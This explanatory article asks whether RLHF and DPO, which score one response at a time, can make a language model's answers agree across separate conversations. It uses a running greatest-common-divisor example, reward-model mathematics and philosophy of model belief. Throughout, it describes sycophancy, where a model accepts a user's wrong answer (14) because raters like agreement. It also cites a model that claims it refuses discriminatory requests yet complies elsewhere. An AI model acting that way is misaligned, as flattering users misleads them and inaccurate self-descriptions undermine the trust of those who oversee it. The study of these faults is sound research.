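# Can preference-based fine-tuning make a language model's answers consistent with one another?

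## How language models are tuned on preferences

Preference-based fine-tuning means training a language model on judgements of which responses are better. A person, or another AI system, compares two or more responses to the same request and picks the best. The developer then adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT in 2022. A simpler alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), followed in 2023. Developers use both to make models helpful, courteous and safe.

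The judgements nearly always concern one request at a time, but people put many related requests to the same model, and its answers can contradict each other. For example, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, the largest whole number that divides both, and the model answers 7. In a separate conversation, a user asks about the same two numbers and adds, "I think it is 14, is that right?" The model answers yes. Each reply reads well on its own because it is short, polite and to the point. Anyone who does the arithmetic can tell that the second reply is wrong, since 14 does not divide 21, but only a reader who sees both conversations can notice the contradiction.

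### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) is to follow a given text. Developers first train it solely to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text where a user might expect an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and where 2009 falls in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

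The prompt $x$ is the text a model receives, and the response $y$ is the text it produces. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. In the running example, the policy might give "7" a probability of 95% after the plain question and "yes" a probability of 80% after the question that mentions 14. Each question has its own distribution over responses, but the same set of parameters produces both.

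Lambert explains that developers commonly treat all the earlier turns of a conversation as part of a "single prompt". A rater comparing replies can therefore see a clash with an earlier answer only if both answers belong to the same conversation. If the user had asked about 14 right after hearing the answer 7, the second prompt would have included that answer, and the rater could have seen the clash.

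### Turning choices into a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good responses that hired contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. This step trains the model to answer prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each showing which of two responses the contractor preferred.

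Rankings cover only the responses that somebody ranked, while the later training needs a score for any response the model might produce. A reward model fills the gap. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. To connect such numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It makes the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depend on the gap between their scores:

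$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then searches for the scores under which the raters' actual choices were most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss:

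$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, $D$ is the set of recorded comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged if the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred responses relative to those of rejected ones.

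*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that the formula assumes each response has a fixed underlying value, and that raters depart from this value with biases whose differences follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. The paper also notes how few comparisons reward models have to learn from. On a public leaderboard where users vote between chatbots, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 times for the average model. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other, once, so the reward model has to work out scores for all other responses from similarities between texts.

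### Reinforcement learning on the score

A reward model lets the developer improve the policy without asking raters about every new response. Ouyang and colleagues drew prompts from another set of about 31,000. For each prompt, the policy produced a response, the reward model scored it, and the round ended. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

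The reward model only approximates what raters like, and unrestrained optimisation can end in text that scores high although no rater would choose it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

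In this formula, $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The dot in $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for all possible responses to $x$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each prompt, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the new policy, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The developer sets $\beta$, which determines how heavily this divergence is penalized. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the reference policy and the less influence the reward has.

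This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Suppose that after "I think it is 14, is that right?" the starting model would answer "yes" 30% of the time and "no, it is 7" the other 70%. Suppose also that the reward model scores "yes" one point higher because it was trained on ratings from people who like to be agreed with. This tendency leads to sycophancy, the shifting of answers towards what the user seems to believe or want. The share of "yes" rises to 76% with $\beta$ at 0.5,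 but only to 41% with $\beta$ at 2. The calculation does not use the answer to the plain question about 56 and 21.

The method worked well for its purpose, as contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. According to Lambert, RLHF has since become one part of a longer sequence of training stages, and many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have dropped the KL penalty.

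### Training without a reward model, or without raters

DPO reaches the same objective by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution above round, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel when both responses answer the same prompt. This leaves a loss that the developer can apply directly to the language model. It raises the probability of the preferred response, compared with the starting model, and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger corrections for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The developer does not need to train a separate reward model, and the language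 model does not need to generate new responses during training. The method does not extend to comparisons between responses to different prompts, because their $Z$ terms would differ and would not cancel.

Two other variants replace human raters. With AI feedback, a language model compares responses. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle. With rewards from automatic checkers, a program tests whether a response is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with a known solution or by running code, and the result is the reward.

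### What the data compare

Each pairwise judgement compares responses to the same prompt, no matter who supplies it. A rater may choose between "7" and a longer reply that shows the working for the plain question, and between "yes" and "no, it is 7" for the question that mentions 14. The data contain no judgement of whether the "7" from the first conversation is consistent with the "yes" from the second.

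The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write the altered reward as $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the KL-penalised objective also stays the same. For example, a reward model could give every response to one prompt ten extra points without changing its fit to the raters' choices or the ideal tuned model.

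In trained reward models, however, these offsets can carry some information about quality across prompts, even though the loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had reward models pick the top 30% from a pool of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, using responses that humans had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For three models trained on pairwise choices, the picks averaged at least 3.20, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, which didn't change the rankings within each prompt. Between 38% and 50% of the picks changed, and their average rating fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points. But the information in the offsets is patchy. In *WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on graded feedback from real conversations was clearly better than Bradley-Terry models at scoring satisfactory responses above unsatisfactory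 ones when the two answered different queries.

The same loss does not compare the scores of a single response under two prompts. If the correct answer is 7, "Yes, that is right" deserves a high score after "I think it is 7" and a low one after "I think it is 14". Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* that the standard objective explicitly trains reward models to rank responses, but never instructions.

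Developers could collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in the usual restriction to one prompt and argue that cross-prompt comparisons can make better reward models. Such comparisons would help place all responses on a common scale of quality, but they would still record only which response is better. A rater might judge that "7" answers one question better than "yes" answers the other, but the resulting data would not show whether the two answers agree.

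Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace several persistent faults of language models, including sycophancy, to specifying and judging behaviour one input at a time. They write the objectives of both RLHF and training on checker rewards as a sum over prompts, in which each term involves one prompt and one response. They argue that each reply "may appear coherent" by itself, while the fault becomes visible only across conversations. But they concede that agreement across prompts may emerge from such objectives at scale, if the model is expressive enough and the training data are broad enough. The form of the objective therefore doesn't settle whether preference-based fine-tuning, when its judgements compare or score responses to one prompt at a time, can make a model's answers to different, related prompts agree with one another or only makes each answer coherent on its own.

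## What it means for answers to be consistent

Local coherence is agreement among the parts of one response, or of one conversation that a judge sees whole. A reply that gives the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 as 7 in its first line and as 14 in its last lacks local coherence. Global consistency is agreement among responses to different prompts in separate conversations that have no text in common. If a model answers 7 in one conversation and accepts 14 in another, its answers are not globally consistent, even though each conversation may be locally coherent.

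### Where "local" ends

Agreement between two answers is local if the model receives the first answer in its prompt when it writes the second. Within a conversation, the prompt includes the earlier turns, so the model can compute its next answer from its previous ones. Two separate conversations share only the model's parameters, unless the chatbot carries notes about the user from one to the next, as some do. An answer in those notes becomes part of the new prompt, so agreement with it is also local.

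In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) show how much it matters whether questions share a chat. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked the answers against basic rules of probability. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score 95% or higher with reviewers than to score 90% or higher. When each question had its own chat, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions of a scenario shared one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the models can apply the rules when they can see their earlier answers.

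Conversations can also share a beginning and then diverge. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a guessing game in which the model secretly picks one of ten numbers and answers yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked for the number in the copy, without adding this exchange to the game. GPT-4o never contradicted itself within the game, according to an AI judge, yet the number it named in the copies changed at 43% of turns on average. Each copy is a separate conversation under the definitions above, so GPT-4o was locally coherent within the game but globally inconsistent across the copies. This is probably because the secret number appeared nowhere in the text, so the model had to generate one each time it was asked.

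### The consistency function

To score agreement across conversations, Pres and colleagues use a consistency function, written φ. It takes a set of prompts with their responses and returns a higher number the better they fit together. Their basic version has the form "if the inputs stand in relation $R$, the outputs must stand in relation $S$":

$$\phi(x_{1:n},\, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big] - 1$$

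Here $x_{1:n}$ stands for the prompts $x_1$ to $x_n$, and $y_{1:n}$ for the responses to them. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement it applies to is true and 0 if it is false. The score is therefore −1 if the prompts are in relation $R$ but the responses are not in relation $S$, and 0 otherwise.

Because a model's responses vary, Pres and colleagues average φ over responses drawn separately for each prompt. In the running example, the model answers "7" to the plain question 95% of the time, and 80% of the time it answers "yes" to the question that mentions 14. If its only other answers are "14" and "no, it is 7", respectively, the two answers agree in 23% of draws (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80), and the average of φ is −0.77.

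This average also penalises randomness. If the model favoured 7 and 14 equally after both prompts, it would behave the same way in both conversations, but the average would still be −0.5. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, instead compare the whole probability distributions over answers, using a measure that is zero when they are identical. Comparing individual sampled answers makes more sense for facts, since a user who asks twice receives two samples, but variety does no harm when the user wants something like a name for a cat.

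The choice of $R$ and $S$ determines what kind of agreement φ measures. An invariance is a change to the prompt that should not change the answer. Moore and colleagues give the example of "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?", which should both get a yes or both get a no. Here $R$ holds if one prompt paraphrases the other, and $S$ holds if the answers mean the same thing, even if they are worded differently, as with "7" and "no, it is 7".

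Other changes to the prompt require a matching change in the answer, a property mathematicians call equivariance. A model that answers "no" to "Does 14 divide 21?" should answer "yes" to "Is it false that 14 divides 21?" Pres and colleagues generalise this into a rule that contradictory statements must receive contradictory verdicts, which is too strict if taken literally. The verdict must flip only between a statement and its exact negation. For statements that merely exclude each other, $S$ should require that the model accepts at most one. For example, "The greatest common divisor is 14" and "The greatest common divisor is 28" contradict each other, but both are false, so a model should reject both.

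*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts the chance that a claim is supported at 0.7 and the chance that it is not at 0.6. The two should sum to 1, and φ can score the size of the error, here −0.3, rather than only whether there is one. Filbry and colleagues use bets to explain the harm of such errors. Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, and an agent gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. It should be willing to pay 60 cents and 50 cents for tickets that each pay a dollar if their event occurs. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1, whichever event happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

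A model's description of itself should match its behaviour. Pres and colleagues call this meta-level consistency, because one response is about the others. A model may say in one conversation that it would not accept a user's wrong answer, then accept one in the next. A developer can fix this mismatch by training the model either to stop agreeing with wrong suggestions or to admit that it agrees with them. Both raise φ equally, although most users would want the model to stop agreeing.

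*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) instead defines consistency by what the model knows. It describes this knowledge as a set of basic statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe", and tests whether an answer follows from them. This is close to what people usually mean by a consistent speaker, but it requires access to the model's stored knowledge, which nobody can simply read, while φ needs only prompts and responses.

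### Accuracy, repeatability, calibration and voting

Consistent answers can be wrong. A model that gives the same incorrect greatest common divisor for two numbers, however the question is worded, is still consistent. True answers to factual questions never contradict each other, so a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

A model is repeatable if it gives the same answer each time it is sent the same prompt. A model could answer "7" every time to the plain question and "yes" every time to the question that mentions 14, which would make it perfectly repeatable but inconsistent. Li and colleagues separated the two properties in tests of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They sent each question twice and worked out how far random variation alone would move the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation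 away from 1. The actual difference from 1 averaged 0.064, about five times as much.

Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often things turn out to be true, averaged over many cases, so a model can be perfectly calibrated and still inconsistent. Suppose half of 100 claims are true. Asked for the probability that each claim is true, a model says 50% every time. Asked for the probability that each is false, it says 90% for fifty claims, of which 45 are false, and 10% for the other fifty, of which 5 are false. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities for any single claim add up to 140% or 60%. Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy all their consistency checks by giving each of three possible labels a probability of one third every time, which would convey nothing about the case at hand. Pres and colleagues count calibration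 as a form of consistency, between a model's stated confidence and its record, but they note that scoring it requires an outside source of correct answers. One can check whether two probabilities add up to 100% without such a source.

Pres and colleagues call their subject "self-consistency", but since 2023 many researchers have used that name for a technique in which a model works through one question many times and a program picks the most common final answer. This voting can improve accuracy on that question, but it only compares answers to the same prompt. In the running example, single answers to the two questions clash 77% of the time. Voting over many samples for each question would make a clash nearly certain, because it would almost always return "7" for the plain question and "yes" for the other.

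### Hard cases

Suppose a model answers in three conversations that Ann is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Carla, and that Carla is older than Ann. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three cannot. A φ that examines only pairs would not detect the inconsistency. Jev's probabilities have the same problem. When Li and colleagues asked about three labels of which exactly one applied, Jev gave each an average probability of 0.38. Any two of these averages sum to 0.76, which is possible, but all three sum to 1.14 when they should sum to 1.

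φ must therefore be able to take in many answers at once, and that makes it costly to compute. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, note that testing a large body of text for logical consistency is hard even in a simplified form. Deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. In practice, a developer has to choose small groups of related questions, and contradictions that need a larger group to show up will escape.

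Perfect consistency may not be desirable across a large set of answers. In the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965, an author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. The claims and the preface cannot all be true, yet the author seems reasonable, as Makinson argued. A language model that has answered a thousand factual questions is in the same position, and should say no if someone asks whether all its answers were right. A φ that requires logical consistency across the whole set would score this reply −1, and the model could avoid the penalty by claiming never to err or by refusing to answer.

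Probabilities remove most of the difficulty. If an author is 99% sure of each of 300 claims, and errors in them are independent, the chance that all are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The author can therefore consistently be 99% sure of every claim and 95% sure that the book contains an error. However, the probability that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the probabilities that each is false. With ten claims at 99%, that sum is 10%, so an author who was almost sure that one of them was false would be incoherent. For large collections of answers, φ should therefore score degrees of confidence rather than true-or-false verdicts.

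Some answers should differ between users. If one shopper puts animal welfare first and another puts price first, a model can recommend different eggs to each without contradicting itself. Moore and colleagues add that even one person's answers on a single topic can reasonably differ, since someone can think euthanasia is morally wrong but not think it should be illegal. They also note that consistency may be the wrong target when a model has to represent a varied population, such as the users of a simulated social network.

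Pres and colleagues fit such cases into φ by making the user's stated values part of the input. Users with the same values should get answers that agree in substance. When two groups' principles call for different behaviour, each user's answer should follow their own group's principles. The user must state these values; the model should not guess them from attributes such as ethnicity. This separates personal advice from sycophancy, at least in clear cases. A model has reason to change its recommendation for a user who prefers cheap eggs, but no reason to change its arithmetic for a user who believes the answer is 14. Many requests involve both values and facts. If a user who values traditional medicine asks whether a herb cures an infection, the model may adapt its advice on what to try, but not its account of whether the herb works. Whoever writes $R$ and $S$ has to decide which parts of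 an answer may change with the user's values.

### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

A contradiction is a fault only in something that ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues therefore distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate a norm of coherence, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. They argue that base models are also arational, but that the norm does apply to models tuned for truthfulness.

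Their argument depends on what a belief is. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but imagination also represents the world, and nothing is wrong with imagining something false. A false belief, however, is defective because it is false. A base model's internal states serve to predict text, which contains many contradictions. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would be good only insofar as it helped predict the next token. If fine-tuning on human feedback rewards truthful responses, truth becomes the standard for the states behind those responses, and they can become beliefs. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so the norm of logical coherence applies to them.

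For degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, Hofweber and colleagues propose a formula that uses the model's own token probabilities:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of responses that assent to "Is it the case that $p$?", such as "yes" or "indeed", and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of responses that dissent. If a model assents with probability 0.3, dissents with probability 0.5 and evades the question the rest of the time, its credence in $p$ is 0.375.

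To explain why such credences should obey the rules of probability, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. One can measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding up the squares. Credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation score 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are closer to the truth either way. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world, so anyone who aims at truth has reason to be coherent.

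The step from human feedback to truth is the weakest part of the argument. Hofweber and colleagues concede that feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe. It may also reward agreement with the user, as in the earlier example of a reward model that scores "yes" one point too high. So if the argument holds, preference-based fine-tuning brings a model under norms of coherence only to the extent that the preferences favour truth. Hofweber and colleagues also point to a conflict of norms. A tuned model has still learned from contradictory text, so an inconsistent answer may be a failure of rationality or a faithful result of its earlier training. They suggest telling the two apart by training models from scratch on text with a controlled amount of contradiction.

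Other philosophers doubt that researchers can measure credences in language models. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They warn that even if credences exist, the usual techniques may fail to track them. Li and colleagues' results with one model, Qwen3.8-27B, support this worry. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. When Li and colleagues took the probabilities from the model's first token, which is close to the formula above, the sum was off by 0.293 on average, mostly because it was too low. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the sum was off by 0.122 and tended to be too high. Part of the incoherence therefore comes from how the probabilities are obtained.

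*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* raises a more radical objection. It argues that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, so if a model has no intentions, its "7" and "yes" mean nothing and cannot contradict each other. But users read these answers as claims about numbers and act on them, and φ can compare the answers as users understand them.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether assuming that a model has beliefs helps predict what it does, leaving aside what beliefs really are. They gave a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, in fields such as kidney disease screening. For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well, ranking 80% to 95% of pairs correctly. Some weaker models had a higher threshold for acting when the same decision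 was framed as a bet, but their answers still tended to follow one underlying number. A model can therefore have something that works like a belief even if its answers aren't perfectly coherent.

It remains unclear whether such a belief would belong to the model or to a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a chatbot's "quasi-beliefs" belong to the thread of a conversation and not to the underlying model. On this view, a "7" in one conversation and a "yes" to 14 in another would be a disagreement between two agents, neither of them incoherent. Smolin and Wilder's evidence suggests an intermediate view. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the preceding reasoning. Yet answers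 that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict those that followed another, so separate conversations with one model have a good deal in common.

The demand for global consistency can be justified by what users need, even if this dispute is never settled. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but it is faulty if two of its pages give different departure times for the same train. People likewise treat a model as one source when they consult it in separate conversations. The developer is then responsible for making the model's answers consistent where people rely on them to agree.

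## Whether scoring one response at a time can produce agreement

Pres and colleagues argued in 2026 that models keep contradicting themselves because their training rewards one response at a time, and that developers should reward agreement directly. Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

1. The training objective is a sum of scores, each of which depends on one prompt and one response.
2. No such sum can favour "the same answer to both prompts" as such, meaning whichever answer it is.
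3. What the objective cannot favour, training does not enforce.

Besides sycophancy, Pres and colleagues discuss two other faults. Models can learn that A is B without learning that B is A, and they can state wrong answers with confidence. Developers usually patch each fault separately, with curated data or better prompts, but Pres and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed. They also don't expect more data to solve the problem, because developers have already used nearly all the text they can easily obtain and the faults persist.

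*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that learning to prevent such errors "requires comparing outputs across prompts". In its example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, but in another conversation it complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

### Two prompts, two answers

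The second step follows from arithmetic. Suppose two prompts ask the same question and the model can only answer A or B. Let AB stand for answering A to the first prompt and B to the second, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for answers to the two prompts. If the objective adds up single-response rewards, AB scores $r_1(A) + r_2(B)$.

A developer who wants agreement, and does not mind which answer the model settles on, needs AA and BB each to score higher than both AB and BA. The scores of AA and BB together would then have to exceed those of AB and BA together:

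$$\big[r_1(A) + r_2(A)\big] + \big[r_1(B) + r_2(B)\big] \;>\; \big[r_1(A) + r_2(B)\big] + \big[r_1(B) + r_2(A)\big]$$

Both sides add up the same four rewards, so $r_1(A) + r_2(A) + r_1(B) + r_2(B)$ would have to be greater than itself. No rewards can meet this condition, whether they come from people, a reward model or an automatic checker. Giving one prompt more weight does not help, because it only rescales that prompt's rewards. If AA and BB tie for the highest score, AB and BA must have that score too.

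Scoring one response at a time is like paying each driver based only on which side of the road that driver uses. A government may not care which side people drive on, as long as they all choose the same one. Under this scheme, it can pay more for one side, which means choosing it, or pay the same for both, which does nothing to prevent collisions. To reward agreement itself, it would have to look at two drivers at once. Pres and colleagues similarly describe training on a consistency function as a cooperative game in which each prompt is a separate player and all players share one reward.

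Randomising the answers doesn't change the result. If the model answers A with probability $p$ to the first prompt and $q$ to the second, the two quantities are:

$$\text{expected reward} = p\,r_1(A) + (1-p)\,r_1(B) + q\,r_2(A) + (1-q)\,r_2(B)$$

$$\text{chance of agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The chance of agreement contains the product $pq$, so raising $p$ increases it when $q$ is above one half and reduces it when $q$ is below. The expected reward contains no such product, so the benefit of raising $p$ is the same whatever the model does on the other prompt. A relational reward adds this product. For example, *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a bonus for giving the same answer to two orderings of a question and a penalty for giving different ones.

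### The best policy for each prompt

RLHF also penalises distance from the starting model, but this penalty is an average over single prompts too. Rafailov and colleagues show that maximising the full objective is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy given earlier, which multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the expression is smallest when $\pi$ matches $\pi^*$ on each prompt separately. The best distribution for one prompt therefore does not depend on the rewards for any other prompt.

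With only two possible answers, the solution depends on the starting odds and on how far the reward for A exceeds the reward for B:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that chooses A and B equally often. A negative lead means B has the higher reward.

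| Reward lead of A on prompt 1 | Reward lead of A on prompt 2 | Chance of A on prompt 1 | Chance of A on prompt 2 | Chance that the answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | −4 | 98% | 2% | 4% |

Agreement is high only when the same answer has a clear lead in reward on both prompts. A large lead on one prompt alone does not raise agreement. The last row corresponds to sycophancy, where raters prefer "7" after the plain question about 56 and 21 but "yes" after the question that suggests 14. Training on these preferences makes the model contradict itself far more often than before. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens either effect, since a lead of 1 with $\beta$ at 0.25 has the same effect as a lead of 4 with $\beta$ at 1.

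When the rewards favor neither answer, the best policy is the starting model, so any agreement it already had remains. If the starting model answered A 95% of the time on each of two prompts, agreement would stay just above 90%. This consistency comes from earlier training, and the preferences neither increase it nor help maintain it.

### The same limit in reinforcement learning

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result about agents that act over time. A Markov reward depends on the agent's current situation, called its state, and its action there, but not on its earlier actions. The paper examines whether such a reward can express every task a designer might have in mind. One way to define a task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward then expresses the task if all acceptable policies earn the same total and every other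 policy earns less.

They proved that no Markov reward expresses some of these tasks. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward ranks these four above all the others. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two policies that repeat an action optimal. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns the task into "do the same in both states". With prompts as states and responses as actions, this is the two-prompt case above.

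Such tasks are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share of these sets rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gave exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express certain kinds of rankings of policies.

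Another example from Abel and colleagues helps distinguish kinds of consistency. In a two-state problem, three of the four policies are acceptable, and only "action 2 in both states" is not. If the three acceptable policies must receive the same total reward, the fourth will receive it too. But if their totals may differ, a reward function that gives action 2 a lower reward than action 1 in each state ranks all three above the fourth.

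Some consistency rules forbid only one combination of answers. For example, a model should accept at most one of the statements "The greatest common divisor is 14" and "The greatest common divisor is 28". A reward that scores one response at a time can rank accepting both last by scoring rejection higher than acceptance in each conversation. But it then ranks rejecting both first, which is a mistake when one of the statements is true. Even this imperfect solution fails for rules that require the same answer to two paraphrases, or opposite answers to a statement and its exact negation.

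Abel and colleagues excluded rewards that depend on history. If the grid agent's state also recorded its last move, a reward function could reward the agent for repeating it. The earlier turns of a conversation give a language model such a record, so preference-based fine-tuning can directly reward consistency within a conversation, but separate conversations don't share one.

### Agreement through right answers

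Rewarding the right answer makes a model's answers agree, even if the reward doesn't measure agreement. If raters prefer "7" to "14" by four points however the user words the question, the model's answers agree 96% of the time, as the table shows. The proof allows a reward that favours a particular answer, as this one does.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, tested this with a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 12 languages. They used DPO to train five models to prefer the correct option to a randomly chosen wrong one. They then measured how similarly each model ranked the options in different languages, on a scale up to 100. The scores started between 60.9 and 76.1 and rose by 1.3 to 12.3 points. A further round of training aimed directly at consistency added another 0.8 to 3.7 points, so training on correct answers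 had not produced all the agreement the models could reach. The gains don't show that what a model learns in one language transfers to the others, because the training rewarded correct answers in all 12.

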